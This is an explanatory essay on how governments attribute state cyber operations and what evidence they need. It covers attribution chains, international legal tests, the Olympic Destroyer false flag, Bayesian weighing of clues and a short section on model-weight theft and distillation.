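# Evidentiary standards for governments publicly attributing state cyber operations

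## What a public attribution is

In November 2026 the Romanian Intelligence Service blamed Turla, a hacking group linked to Russia, for a cyberattack on a Romanian government body in December 2025. The service said it had coordinated with partners in the European Union and NATO. Russia's embassy in Bucharest replied that Moscow had not controlled the attack and that Romania had provided no evidence, according to EconoTimes' *Romania Attributes 2025 Government Cyberattack to Russian-Linked Turla* (2026).

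A public attribution is a government's open statement that a named state, or a body tied to it, carried out a cyber operation. The United States made its first in 2014, when it charged five members of China's People's Liberation Army with hacking American companies, and almost no other government made any until 2017, according to Eichensehr (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*. The practice has since spread, even to states that are usually accused. In June 2023 Russia's security service, the FSB, accused the US National Security Agency of compromising thousands of Apple phones to spy on Russian diplomats. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, compared 164 accusations by the United States, Germany, Australia and Japan, and found no clear shared understanding among states of how to make one responsibly. There is still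 no settled standard for how sure a government must be before it accuses another state, or how much of its evidence it must then show.

The word "attribution" also covers two other activities. Technical attribution uses forensics and intelligence to trace an operation to machines, tools and operators. Legal attribution determines whether conduct counts as a state's own under the international law of state responsibility. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as a military cyber unit, and in some circumstances for that of outsiders, such as hackers who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, a joint study by Chinese and European lawyers, that merely approving of what the hackers did is not enough to make a state responsible.

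A government can have any one of these without the others. Belgacom, a Belgian telecoms company, suffered a long-running intrusion, and the evidence pointed to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Yet Broeders, De Busser and Pawlak (2020), in *Three tales of attribution in cyberspace*, list it as an attack that had never led to an attribution. They reserve "accusation" for the public step, and think most arguments about public attribution are really about accusing. Governments can also accuse in private, by summoning an ambassador or delivering a formal protest. The Obama administration reportedly warned Russia privately in August and September 2016, before going public about the hacking of the Democratic National Committee.

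Some disclosures stop short of blaming a state. Austria's Foreign Ministry announced in November 2026 that hackers had breached one of its websites, but told Antoniuk that it had attributed the incident to no one (*Hackers breach Austrian Foreign Ministry website, access diplomats' contact details*, 2026). Greece's cybersecurity chief went a little further, linking an attack on the Greek Foreign Ministry to a known Chinese hacker group (ProtoThema, *Greek Foreign Ministry cyberattack linked to known Chinese hacker group*, 2026), but "a Chinese group" could mean a unit of the Chinese state or just some people in China. In March 2023, German and South Korean agencies deliberately left a similar ambiguity in a joint warning about a group called Kimsuky, mentioning only in a footnote that security researchers regularly link it to North Korean intelligence. The Russian embassy also relied on the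 difference between identifying a group and proving state control when it denied that Moscow "controlled" the Romanian attack, since one can accept everything said about Turla's tools and still dispute who gave the orders.

Governments can also make accusations before the technical evidence supports them. In May 2007 Estonia's prime minister appeared to accuse the Russian government of a wave of attacks on Estonian networks, saying that some of them came from servers of Russian state authorities. Within weeks the defence minister conceded that there was "not sufficient evidence of a governmental role", only an indication that one was possible.

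A public attribution does not replace a legal one, so it cannot by itself justify countermeasures, the otherwise unlawful acts that international law lets a wronged state take against the state responsible. Chen and colleagues write that countermeasures require a wrongful act attributable to that state under the law of state responsibility. The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands all describe the decision to accuse as political, not legal.

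### The forms an accusation takes

The simplest form of public attribution is a statement by a minister, a ministry or an agency. It addresses the public, the accused and other governments, and it doesn't have to include evidence. In October 2017 a British minister told the BBC that North Korea was behind WannaCry, the ransomware that had locked computers across the National Health Service that May. He declined to explain how the government knew.

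A technical advisory is meant for the people who run a company's network. It lists indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and malicious files an intruder has used, so that they can search their own systems for them. The accusation may take up a single line. In June 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security published details of DeltaCharlie, malware for managing a network of hijacked computers, and mentioned that the network was North Korea's. Advisories and similar technical reports were the most common way to publish an attribution in the cases Rupp and Paulus studied. Their technical detail supports the accusation less than its volume suggests, because indicators connect an intrusion to a group, and connecting the group to a state requires other information.

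Indictments give more detail. The 2014 US indictment ran to fifty-six pages and named individual officers, since a state cannot be indicted. An indictment looks like the most solid kind of accusation because a prosecutor should have evidence fit for a court, but China and Russia do not extradite their citizens, so most of these cases will never go to trial. Without a trial, no judge tests the evidence, and the indictment remains a detailed allegation. Broeders and colleagues regard bringing an indictment when no trial is expected as a misuse of criminal law for foreign policy.

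Through sanctions, the US Treasury can freeze the assets of the people and organisations it lists, and the accompanying press release sets out the accusation. A presidential order of 2015 created a sanctions programme for cyber operations, and in December 2016 the administration used it against Russia's intelligence services over interference in that year's election. Of the four countries in Rupp and Paulus, only the United States has made a first accusation through sanctions or criminal charges. It also tends to use several forms of attribution for the same operation. After the Sony Pictures hack, it issued a statement, then imposed sanctions, then brought criminal charges, over nearly four years.

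Finally, allies can make an accusation together. In December 2017 six governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry within about a day of each other, but their wording differed. Britain's cyber agency assessed it as "highly likely" that a North Korean group was responsible. Australia confirmed the finding, citing its own intelligence agencies and its allies. Japan supported the American announcement, and New Zealand supported its partners' decision to speak out. A government can join such an effort without making its own assessment, so accusations from six governments may rest on only two or three investigations.

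### What accusations are for

Officials most often mention deterrence as a reason for public attribution. "We will change behavior", the FBI's director said when the United States charged Iranian hackers in 2016. The record is mixed. After the 2014 charges, American officials told reporters that the Chinese military had cut back its commercial hacking. But in December 2018 the United States indicted hackers linked to a different Chinese body, the Ministry of State Security, for thefts that had begun in 2014, the same year as the earlier charges. Eichensehr finds it more plausible that accusations deter individuals. A named officer cannot safely travel to any country that might extradite him, and he may lose money held abroad. This matters to a Russian who holidays in Western Europe, but hardly affects a North Korean who was never allowed to travel abroad.

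Defense is a more modest aim and probably a more achievable one. Someone who knows an intruder's methods can block them. It is less clear how much naming the state adds. Knowing the state can help a company work out what the intruder is after, since spies and thieves want different files, but the head of Dragos, a firm that protects industrial control systems, has said there is "no value to our customers" in identifying their attackers.

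An accusation can also be a step toward a response. A state may direct countermeasures only at the state responsible, so it has to decide which state that is. It could decide this in secret, but onlookers who see only the countermeasure may then mistake it for an unprovoked act. A government that makes an accusation also comes under pressure to act, and some stay silent for that reason. Others stay silent to protect their sources and methods (the agents, intercepts and access behind the intelligence) or because they fear being wrong.

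Building norms is the slowest purpose. The scholars Martha Finnemore and Duncan Hollis call an accusation an "opening bid". One government says what happened and why it was wrong, others agree or object, and over many rounds a rule may form. Eichensehr adds that states cannot usefully argue about whether conduct was acceptable until they agree on what happened. This is one of her main reasons for wanting accusers to publish evidence.

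Each of these aims requires something different from an attribution. To deter a guilty state, which already knows what it did, the accuser mainly has to show that it knows too. Network administrators need the indicators immediately but can wait to learn who was responsible. A government asking its neighbours to back sanctions has to persuade people who have seen none of the intelligence. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, makes the related point that the kind of attribution that matters depends on what the decision-maker wants to do with it.

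### Four questions in one phrase

People who ask what "standard of evidence" a government met may be asking any of four things.

1. How sure is the government?
2. How sure should it be before it accuses, or before it acts?
3. Who has to prove what?
4. How much must the government show?

The first is a factual question about some analysts' state of mind. The second is about the standard of proof, or how strong the evidence must be before anyone accepts a claim or acts on it. The third is about the burden of proof, or which side must supply the evidence. The fourth is about substantiation, which means giving evidence for an accusation, in public or in private.

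A government's confidence in an attribution does not determine how much evidence it publishes. Ukraine's intelligence community blamed Russia for the 2015 attack on its power grid "with utter certainty", in the words of a *Wired* report that Eichensehr quotes, but offered no proof. By contrast, a 2022 American-led advisory on Russian threats included private companies' findings about three hacking groups associated with the FSB, while noting that the American and British governments had formally attributed only one of them.

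Different questions about an attribution matter to different people. How sure the government is matters most to the officials choosing a response and to close allies, who may get to read the underlying intelligence. How sure it should be matters to the lawyers who would defend a countermeasure, and very much to the accused state, because a countermeasure against the wrong state may itself be unlawful. Judges care who bears the burden of proof. It is unclear whether that term applies outside a courtroom. The Chinese lawyers in Chen and colleagues would extend it to any dispute between two states, while their European co-authors would keep it, in its technical sense, for courts and tribunals. How much evidence the government shows matters to everyone without a security clearance, including most foreign governments, journalists, independent researchers and the country's own voters.

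Separating these questions makes the Romanian exchange easier to understand. The embassy's complaint that Romania had provided no evidence concerns the fourth question. It has no bearing on the first, since the Romanian service could be certain and right and still publish nothing. An outsider could not tell that case from a bad guess.

Intelligence agencies answer the first question with a confidence level, a rating of how well their sources and reasoning support a judgment. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, defined three levels for cyber attribution in a 2018 guide that Rupp and Paulus quote. High confidence means "beyond a reasonable doubt with no reasonable alternative". Moderate means clear and convincing evidence, with only circumstantial cases for the alternatives. Low means that more than half of the evidence points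 one way but significant gaps remain. The first two definitions borrow the language of courts, which makes the first question easier to confuse with the second, though no judge or opposing counsel has tested the analysts' view. High confidence is not certainty, and Sophos' *confidence assessment* warns that the security firm's own high-confidence judgments might be wrong. Officials can be less careful. SC Magazine's *nation state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks* quotes a claim that when the White House names a culprit from the podium, as it did over Sony and NotPetya, confidence is "100 percent". A paper that ODNI (2024) released calls for serious thought about refining or replacing the scale. The public seldom learns the rating, since only a few of the 164 accusations came with any level of confidence or likelihood.

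### Model weights and distillation

The same four questions arise when an AI model is stolen. A trained model consists largely of weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers that its developer produces through long and expensive computation. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission.

Distillation does not require a copy of the model's weights. Someone asks a model a very large number of questions and trains a second model on the answers, which gives the second model some of the first one's abilities. This may take only an ordinary customer account, whereas stealing weights means getting into the place where the developer keeps them. The American accusations against Chinese firms in 2026 were about distillation. A charge of weight theft would need different evidence. It contains two claims, that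 a state broke in and that it now holds a usable copy (the possession claim). Proof of a break-in does not establish the possession claim.

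## From a machine to a state: the steps of an attribution

To show that a state carried out an intrusion, investigators have to trace it to a machine, work out who was using the machine, find out who that person works for, and connect the employer to a government. They can succeed at one step and fail at the next.

Lin uses a hypothetical case to show how much the answers can differ. An intruder takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a hijacked computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. The hijacker, George, is a Chinese citizen who is working from Greece and belongs to a Russian crime group. The group's boss, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior FSB officer. Over dinner two weeks earlier, the two men didn't talk about hacking, but Ivan complained about some activity at a Defense Department site in San Francisco. An investigator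 could truthfully connect the intrusion to the United States, Greece, China or Russia, depending on where they stopped.

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, expect uncertainty to grow as an investigation moves from technical questions to political ones. Log files can often show how an intruder got in, but rarely why. An investigation may also start with a human source who warns of an operation before any alarm goes off. Under ODNI's 2018 guide to cyber attribution, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025), investigators examine the attacker's habits, malware and infrastructure, then the likely intent, then outside material such as security firms' reports. They should consider rival explanations before settling on a confidence level.

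### The machine

At this step, the claim is only that the intrusion came from particular computers. The first evidence is usually internet addresses, malicious files and logs from the victim's system. In Lin's example, the address leads to Karen's internet provider. Investigators may be able to get her name from the provider with a subpoena, unless it has deleted the record or many of its customers share one address. Her computer may contain malware that regularly contacts an address in Greece. To examine the Greek computer, American investigators have to ask the Greek authorities for help or hack into it themselves.

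Investigators can lose the trail at any of these hops. Tor, a network that sends encrypted traffic through many computers around the world, makes that more likely. Even so, Eichensehr wrote in 2020 that tracing attacks to machines had improved substantially within a few years, though tying them to individuals and to the states directing them remained complicated.

The usual mistake is to confuse a machine in the middle of the chain with the chain's origin, or the machine's owner with its user. Traffic from a government server, like the traffic Estonia's prime minister cited in 2007, shows that someone used the server, but that may have been the government or someone who had broken in.

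The evidence available to investigators also depends on how the attacker got control of the machine. The owner of a hijacked computer may have noticed nothing. If the attacker rented a server, the hosting company may have registration details and logs, and a server the attacker owns may reveal a physical location. Attackers also reuse servers to save money and effort, which lets investigators connect one intrusion with another.

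### The operator

The next claim is that a particular person, or at least the people behind some earlier intrusions, was at the keyboard. Much of the evidence consists of the intruders' habits.

Programmers reuse code, so shared code can link two pieces of malware to the same developers. Researchers were reasonably certain that the people who wrote Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, had also written a spying tool called Duqu, because the two shared key modules whose code wasn't widely available. Shared code is much weaker evidence when anyone can get it. It can also come from a shared supplier. The security firm FireEye found what it called "digital quartermasters", who provided the same software to several hacking groups. Criminals also copy techniques from published research on state hackers for their own attacks, according to Jon DiMaggio in TechTarget's *Case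 study*.

Investigators also use attackers' working hours as evidence. According to the 2014 American indictment, the Chinese officers set their malware to stop checking for instructions at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, which matched the business day in Shanghai. The same schedule also matched the business day in Singapore, Manila and Perth. Rid and Buchanan say this kind of evidence is easy to fake, but that investigators widely use it to support what they already suspect.

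In 2014 the security firm Kaspersky reported on Careto, an espionage tool written on machines with Spanish settings. The code contained Spanish slang that the firm's researchers thought a non-native speaker would be unlikely to use. These clues are some evidence of a Spanish-speaking author, but a careful impostor would try to plant the same ones.

Operators' mistakes are often the best evidence. The man who ran Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username that he had used years earlier in a post containing his real email address. A leader of the hacking collective Anonymous once forgot to switch on Tor before joining a chat that the FBI was watching. Rid and Buchanan found that the most convincing published evidence generally came from such mistakes, so the published successes disproportionately involve careless attackers. *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying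 attribution in targeted attacks* (2016) goes further and calls the foundation of attribution in commercial threat intelligence "shaky".

Evidence of human habits may also become scarcer. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people leave fewer clues when AI carries out more of their attack, and that an attacker could tell an AI to write scripts in another group's style. Investigators could still consider motive, and might still be able to trace money or stolen data.

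### The organisation

Investigators who have a hacker's name still have to show whom the person was working for. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, did this in 2014 with a hacker who used the handle "cpyy". Its researcher Nathaniel Hartley used website registration data to connect the handle to a man named Chen Ping, then found Chen's blogs and an online photo album. A folder called "office" contained pictures of military hats, equipment and buildings. Hartley used these to pinpoint an address in Shanghai, the headquarters of Unit 61486 of the People's Liberation Army.

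Rid and Buchanan find this convincing because several kinds of source agreed. They also report that FireEye and Kaspersky were more skeptical of research into online personas. One reason for caution is that a photograph of an office can show where someone works without showing that his employer ordered a particular hack. He may have done it for himself or for another client.

The difficulty of an operation can shorten the list of suspects. Stuxnet's makers needed obscure details of the Iranian plant, and they had to test the attack on centrifuges of the same model, which are expensive and hard to obtain. Few governments could have done that, and probably no private group. But this reasoning rarely narrows the list to one suspect.

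Governments have a large advantage at this stage because they can draw on intercepts and human sources. In 1998 American investigators discovered Moonlight Maze, a long series of intrusions into the Pentagon, NASA and other bodies. They started from the digital traces, then added signals intelligence and human sources. They also checked old overhead images of suspect buildings for recently installed communications equipment. This additional intelligence let them attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. According to press reports cited in C4ISRNET's *Why the government will publicly name the hackers who attack the US* (2018), highly placed sources close to Russia's president helped the United States understand the 2016 election interference.

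An intercepted call between the people who ordered an operation can show who was responsible, which malware alone would not. But sources can lie, analysts can misread intercepts, and outsiders usually can't check either kind of evidence. Without direct evidence, analysts rely on similar past cases, plausible motives and the political context. Jim Richberg, a US intelligence official, told C4ISRNET that this might support only moderate confidence.

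Prejudice can do a lot of damage when investigators move from identifying the attackers to naming a state. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators correctly discovering that a few Saudi Shia activists were behind Shamoon, the 2012 attack that disabled 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco. The investigators might then assume, without evidence, that Iran had given the activists their orders.

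### The state

International law has several tests for the last link. They come from the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Chen and colleagues explain how the articles apply to cyber operations.

State responsibility is easiest to establish when a state organ carried out the operation. Whatever an organ's members do in their official capacity is the state's conduct, even if they disobey orders. A state is therefore responsible if a military officer uses official equipment to shut down another country's power grid without permission, but not if he steals credit card numbers purely to enrich himself. A group with no legal status can also count as an organ if it depends completely on the state and has no autonomy.

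A second rule covers bodies that are not part of the state but that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. Examples might include a private security firm with a contract for national cyber defence and an internet provider that the law requires to carry out surveillance. The state is responsible for what such a body does in its governmental role, even when the body exceeds its authority, but not for the body's ordinary business.

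The hard cases involve private hackers, whose acts are attributable to a state only if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. Instructions are the simplest case, in which the state asks for an operation and the hackers carry it out. The state is not responsible for anything they do beyond what it asked, although it is responsible when its own officers disobey orders. Direction seems to mean guiding a group over time without giving express orders, though courts and scholars have said little about it.

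Control has had far more attention. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and equipped. The court held that this support did not make the contras' abuses American acts, because that would have required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The court applied the same test in the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), where it declined to attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia. The state must control each operation in question, and general influence over the group is not enough.

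Chen and colleagues take effective control to mean that the state controls an operation from start to finish and could make it fail. In an example they borrow, a state would have effective control if it secretly hired a software company to put malicious code into a widely used program, oversaw the work, and made sure the program reached its targets.

This is a demanding standard, and a state that works through deniable proxies can stay just below it. Some scholars therefore prefer the looser "overall control" test, which the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal adopted in the *Tadić* case in 1999. A state meets that test if it supports an organised armed group and helps plan or coordinate its activities. Chen and colleagues think it premature to call the *Tadić* test the law for cyber operations. They add that many hacker collectives are too loosely organised to meet even this test.

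Tolerating, sheltering or encouraging hackers does not satisfy any of these tests, and neither does giving them money and tools. A state that knows about an operation and lets it go ahead may still have broken a duty of its own. The court found in 2007 that Serbia had violated its obligation to prevent genocide, even though the killings were not legally Serbia's acts. Accusing a government of tolerating a hack therefore requires different evidence from accusing it of directing one. The first accusation requires evidence that officials knew of the hack and could have acted. The second requires evidence of an order or of close supervision, which investigators will seldom find on the victim's server.

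In Lin's story, Ivan's grumbling over dinner was not an instruction, even if Sergey took it as a hint. Russia would probably not be legally responsible for George's intrusion, even though a Russian crime group carried it out and a Russian intelligence officer was pleased. A good deal of the real evidence about "Russian-linked" or "Chinese-linked" hackers may fit a similar story. *Honing Cyber Attribution* (Canfil, 2016) argues that states are likely to back private hackers under much narrower conditions than people usually suppose.

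### Olympic Destroyer

In February 2018, malware hit the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It temporarily took the Games' website offline, preventing some people from printing their tickets, and knocked out the Wi-Fi reporters were using, according to SBS's *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat*. Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* reports that it also reached two resort hotels, a ski resort software company, and the IT company Atos in France.

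Suspicion soon fell on several countries. Russia had a motive because its athletes faced a ban over state-sponsored doping, as Silicon UK's *Olympic Destroyer Malware Used False Flags* recounts. Some analysts saw similarities to Chinese groups, and others to Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* concluded that the overlaps in the code had produced many leads but did not identify the attacker, and suggested that someone might have mixed them on purpose.

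The clue against Lazarus looked especially good. The Russian company Kaspersky obtained access to an infected server at one of the hotels, studied the part of the malware that wiped files, and published its findings on its research blog, Securelist. The wiper overwrote files with zeros, 4,096 bytes at a time, much like a wiper from Bluenoroff, a branch of Lazarus. This was a weak link, since the Bluenoroff version also renamed each file before deleting it. But the two programs had identical "Rich headers". A Rich header is a block of data that Microsoft's standard tools insert in a program when they build it, listing which tools and versions produced its parts. The match suggested that the same people had built both programs on the same set-up.

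Then the analysts compared the header with the program it was supposed to describe. The header listed Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft programming package from the 1990s. But the wiper referred to a Windows file that didn't exist when that package came out, and its start-up code matched Visual Studio 2010. When the analysts built a nearly identical program with the 2010 version, they got a completely different header. Someone had copied the Bluenoroff header into the wiper to make it look North Korean.

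They also found a version without the forged header. Someone in France had uploaded it to a malware-scanning service on 9 February, the day of the attack. Its header looked genuine, and the attackers had removed the hour's delay before the malware shut a computer down. According to its timestamp, it was created less than two hours after the attack on the hotels. Kaspersky guessed that the attackers had been in a hurry and had forgotten to add the forged header.

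The mismatch between header and code is very strong evidence of forgery. Other researchers could look for it themselves instead of trusting Kaspersky, because the firm published identifiers for both versions of the wiper. The forgotten version is weaker evidence because attackers can fake timestamps too.

It is less clear how close Kaspersky came to blaming the wrong country, because its two accounts seem to differ. Its press release, *The Olympic False Flag*, says its researchers had preliminarily concluded that Lazarus was responsible, but went back to the clue because the motive and methods didn't fit. Its Securelist post says the match had felt like a false flag "from the beginning".

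Kaspersky's Vitaly Kamluk told reporters he was certain that the attackers had planted the fake, but he did not know who they were. Kaspersky noticed that the attackers had used the privacy service NordVPN and the hosting company MonoVM, as the Russian-speaking group Sofacy had done before, but anyone can buy those services. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (2025) attributes the attack to Sandworm, a group within the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and says that mistakes such as reused infrastructure exposed the group. If this attribution is correct, the precise technical match pointed to the wrong country, even though the vague suspicion about doping had pointed to the right one.

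The forgery may not have failed, either. The Cipher Brief suggests that false flags may be meant to weaken the public's trust in attribution generally, and with it the political will to respond, rather than to fool intelligence services, which have other sources to check against. A fake that researchers expose might do that nearly as well as one they miss.

### What two clues are worth

How much a clue should move an investigator depends on how often it would turn up if somebody else were guilty. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the chance of finding the clue if the suspect did it, divided by the chance of finding it if someone else did. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

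odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

Here is an example with invented numbers. Before examining the malware, investigators think there is a 20 percent chance that State A was behind an intrusion. This prior equals odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The investigators then find two clues.

- The malware contains code that State A's hackers have used before. Such code turns up in 50 percent of A's operations and 5 percent of everyone else's, so the likelihood ratio is 10.
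- The intruders kept office hours in State A's capital. All of A's operations fit those hours, and so do 25 percent of everyone else's, so the likelihood ratio is 4.

If the clues are independent, meaning that other attackers with A's code are no more likely than those without it to keep A's hours, the investigators can multiply. The odds become 0.25 × 10 × 4 = 10, or 10 to 1, which is a probability of about 91 percent.

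But suppose the only other attackers who have A's code are forgers trying to frame A, and they all work A's hours too. Both clues then appear together in 5 percent of other attackers' operations, compared with 50 percent of A's. The ratio for the pair is 10, the same as for the code alone. The odds that A is responsible are therefore 2.5 to 1, a probability of about 71 percent. The office hours add no evidence, and the risk of wrongly blaming A is 29 percent instead of 9 percent.

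| What the investigators have | Combined ratio | Chance that State A did it |
|---|---|---|
| No clues yet | none | 20% |
| Code match only | 10 | 71% |
| Code and hours, independent | 40 | 91% |
| Code and hours, one forger could plant both | 10 | 71% |
| The same, but copying is common and 25% of other attackers' operations have both clues | 2 | 33% |
| One forger could plant both, plus an intercept (ratio 20) that the forger could not fake | 200 | 98% |

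More technical clues would add little if the same forger could have planted them too. An intercept helps because it comes from a source the forger can't easily reach. The table also shows that publishing an attacker's code helps defenders but gives everyone else the means to imitate the attacker, which makes the code weaker evidence afterwards.

The value of a code match therefore depends heavily on how common forgers are. Kevin Mandia, the head of the security firm Mandiant, told a conference that modern states may not want to use false flags because they don't want everyone doing it, SC Magazine reported. If he is right, forgers are rare and code matches are stronger evidence, though Olympic Destroyer suggests that states' restraint has limits.

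Even genuine clues can be nearly useless if skilled attackers all behave alike. *ARCANE* (2026) tested a Bayesian system for recognising returning attackers in an 18-month simulation. The system's average confidence stayed at roughly 0.15 to 0.20, far below the 0.85 required for a high-confidence attribution, and did not improve with more months of data. The paper's explanation is that sophisticated attackers were too similar in the features the system could observe. The result comes from simulated attackers and one kind of data, so it doesn't show that an agency with intercepts would do as badly.

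Rid and Buchanan distrust this sort of formalism because they think it can imply a precision that investigators don't have. They insist that no routine can calculate an attribution, and they are right that nobody knows the true ratios in a real case. But investigators don't need the ratios to ask whether one person could have planted all the clues, and the answer can matter more than the number of clues.

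### Multiplying the links

The same care applies to the chain as a whole. The probability that every link holds is

P(machine) × P(operator, given the machine) × P(organisation, given the machine and operator) × P(state, given all the rest)

Each factor is a conditional probability that assumes the earlier links are correct. Suppose investigators are 95 percent sure of the machine. If the machine is right, they are 90 percent sure of the operator; if the operator is also right, they are 90 percent sure of the organisation; and if the organisation is right too, they are 80 percent sure that the state directed it. Their confidence in the whole chain is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 62 percent. To be 90 percent sure of a chain with four equally strong links, they would need to be more than 97 percent sure of each one.

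The product is higher when the organisation is a military unit acting officially, because the last factor is then close to 1. In the example above, it would rise to about 76 percent.

The product is the probability that the whole account is true, but the state may be guilty even if part of the account is wrong. Investigators might name the wrong officer in the right unit, or never identify an officer but learn from a source in the ministry that the minister gave the order. The product is therefore a minimum for the probability that the state did it, and separate evidence about the state can raise that probability well above the minimum. Without such evidence, a government that is nearly certain which group broke in may be much less certain who sent it. The government should apply its threshold for making an accusation to the probability that the state was responsible.

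## How sure a government should be

Courts, prosecutors and agencies already use several thresholds for deciding when evidence is strong enough. The table lists five, from least to most strict.

| Standard | What it means | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds | Specific facts would lead a sensible person to believe the claim | UN fact-finding missions and, roughly, US sanctions listings |
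| Probable cause | There is a fair probability that the suspect committed the crime, which can be less than 50 percent | US arrests and indictments |
| Balance of probabilities, or preponderance of the evidence | The claim is more likely true than false | Most civil lawsuits |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The claim is much more likely true than false | Some civil cases with grave consequences, such as ending a parent's rights |
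| Beyond reasonable doubt | No rational doubt remains | Criminal convictions |

The first two standards overlap, and some countries treat them as one. Chen and colleagues also list prima facie evidence, which is enough to establish a fact unless the other side rebuts it. Judges rarely attach numbers to these standards. A balance of probabilities means more than 50 percent, and lawyers tend to guess around 90 percent or higher for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

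To put someone on a sanctions list, the US Treasury needs reason to believe that the person meets the criteria in a presidential order. It can rely on classified reports and hearsay. A listed person can sue, but the judge will ask whether the Treasury had substantial evidence and acted rationally, a lower standard than proving that the listing was correct. The European Union's top court requires a "sufficiently solid factual basis" for a listing. *Attribution*, a guide to governments' statements from NATO's cyber defence research centre (CCDCOE), records Germany's position that EU cyber sanctions on a person or organisation do not in themselves legally attribute anything to a state.

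A US indictment requires probable cause. A grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens hears the prosecutor's evidence with no defence lawyer in the room, and 12 of them have to agree. Under Justice Department policy, which is stricter, prosecutors should bring charges only if they expect to win at trial with admissible evidence. This is a good reason to take an indictment more seriously than "probable cause" suggests, even if the case never comes to trial. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the hacker is guilty, but the jury doesn't have to decide whether a government sent him unless the government's role is part of the crime charged.

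None of these standards governs a public accusation alone, which freezes no assets and jails nobody. As Eichensehr explains, international law requires a state to attribute an operation only if it wants to respond in a way that would otherwise be unlawful, such as by using force in self-defence or taking countermeasures. The Chinese lawyers in Chen and colleagues worry a good deal about false accusations, but they accept that a false accusation may not be a wrongful act if no such response follows. A government can apparently accuse another on a hunch without breaking international law, although doing so would be foolish.

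### What the International Court of Justice has required

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has often had to decide whether a state was behind an act it denied. Its first case, *Corfu Channel* (1949), arose after mines in Albanian waters struck two British destroyers in October 1946 and killed more than forty sailors. Britain couldn't prove who had laid the mines. The court held that Albania's control of its waters did not show that it knew about the mines, and did not shift the burden of proof to Albania. But because a state's control of its territory can put direct evidence out of the victim's reach, the court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt". It concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge, because Albania watched the channel closely.

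Britain had also suggested that Yugoslav ships laid the mines with Albania's connivance. The main evidence was a former Yugoslav naval officer's account, which the court found far too weak for such a serious charge.

A server abroad presents the same difficulty as a minefield in another state's waters. Some writers would go further than the court and require the state whose networks an attack came from to prove that it was not responsible. Chen and colleagues find no basis for that in current law.

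*Corfu Channel* also bears on evidence that a government obtains by hacking. Britain had swept the minefield without Albania's permission, and the court condemned the sweep but used the evidence it produced. The Chinese lawyers in Chen and colleagues think that unlawfully obtained evidence should not support a public attribution. Their European co-authors think a government may rely on such evidence but must answer separately for how it was obtained. The Chinese view would rule out much of the best evidence, since investigators rarely have a foreign government's permission to search its servers.

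The United States withdrew from the proceedings in *Nicaragua* (1986), but the court still required "convincing evidence" of Nicaragua's claims, so far as the case allowed. It was wary of press reports because many reports of the same fact may come from one source, and together are then no stronger evidence than that source alone. It was similarly cautious about the American claim that Nicaragua was arming rebels in El Salvador, which the United States had used to partly justify its actions. The court was not satisfied that Nicaragua's government was responsible for the weapons that reached the rebels.

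The *Oil Platforms* case is probably the closest to a dispute over a cyberattack. In October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. Three days later the US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms in what Washington called self-defence. Iran denied firing the missile and suggested that Iraq had done it to widen the Iran-Iraq war.

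The American evidence was of several kinds, and the ICJ (2003) found a weakness in each:

- Satellite and aerial pictures were supposed to show Iranian missile sites within range, but the court did not find the images clear enough.
- Fragments of missiles from earlier attacks pointed to a Chinese-made model that the United States said Iran was firing, but investigators had recovered no fragments of this one.
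- A Kuwaiti officer said that he had seen the missile pass overhead. He gave his statement ten years later, and the Arabic version did not include the missile's bearing, which the English version did.
- Iran's president had threatened to attack the United States three months earlier, but the threat did not show who had carried out this attack.
- Lloyd's Maritime Information Service and *Jane's Intelligence Review* had blamed Iran, but the court could not tell what their evidence was.

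The United States had to prove that Iran was responsible, and the judges found that it had not. They did not decide whether Iran or Iraq was the more likely culprit. Much of this evidence resembles what analysts use when they lack an intercept or a human source: similar past attacks, a plausible motive, and other people's reports. *Oil Platforms* suggests that a court would want more direct evidence before excusing the use of force.

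The court didn't say which standard the evidence had failed to meet. Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticised that omission in a separate opinion. The only general agreement she saw was that graver charges require more confidence in the evidence.

In its 2007 *Bosnian Genocide* judgment, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, and applied the same standard to whether the acts were attributable to Serbia. Chen and colleagues consider this close to proof beyond reasonable doubt, although the court did not use that phrase. For the lesser charge that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, the court required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. The gravity of the charge explains this strictness better than any analogy with criminal trials, since state responsibility under the Genocide Convention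 is not criminal, according to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007).

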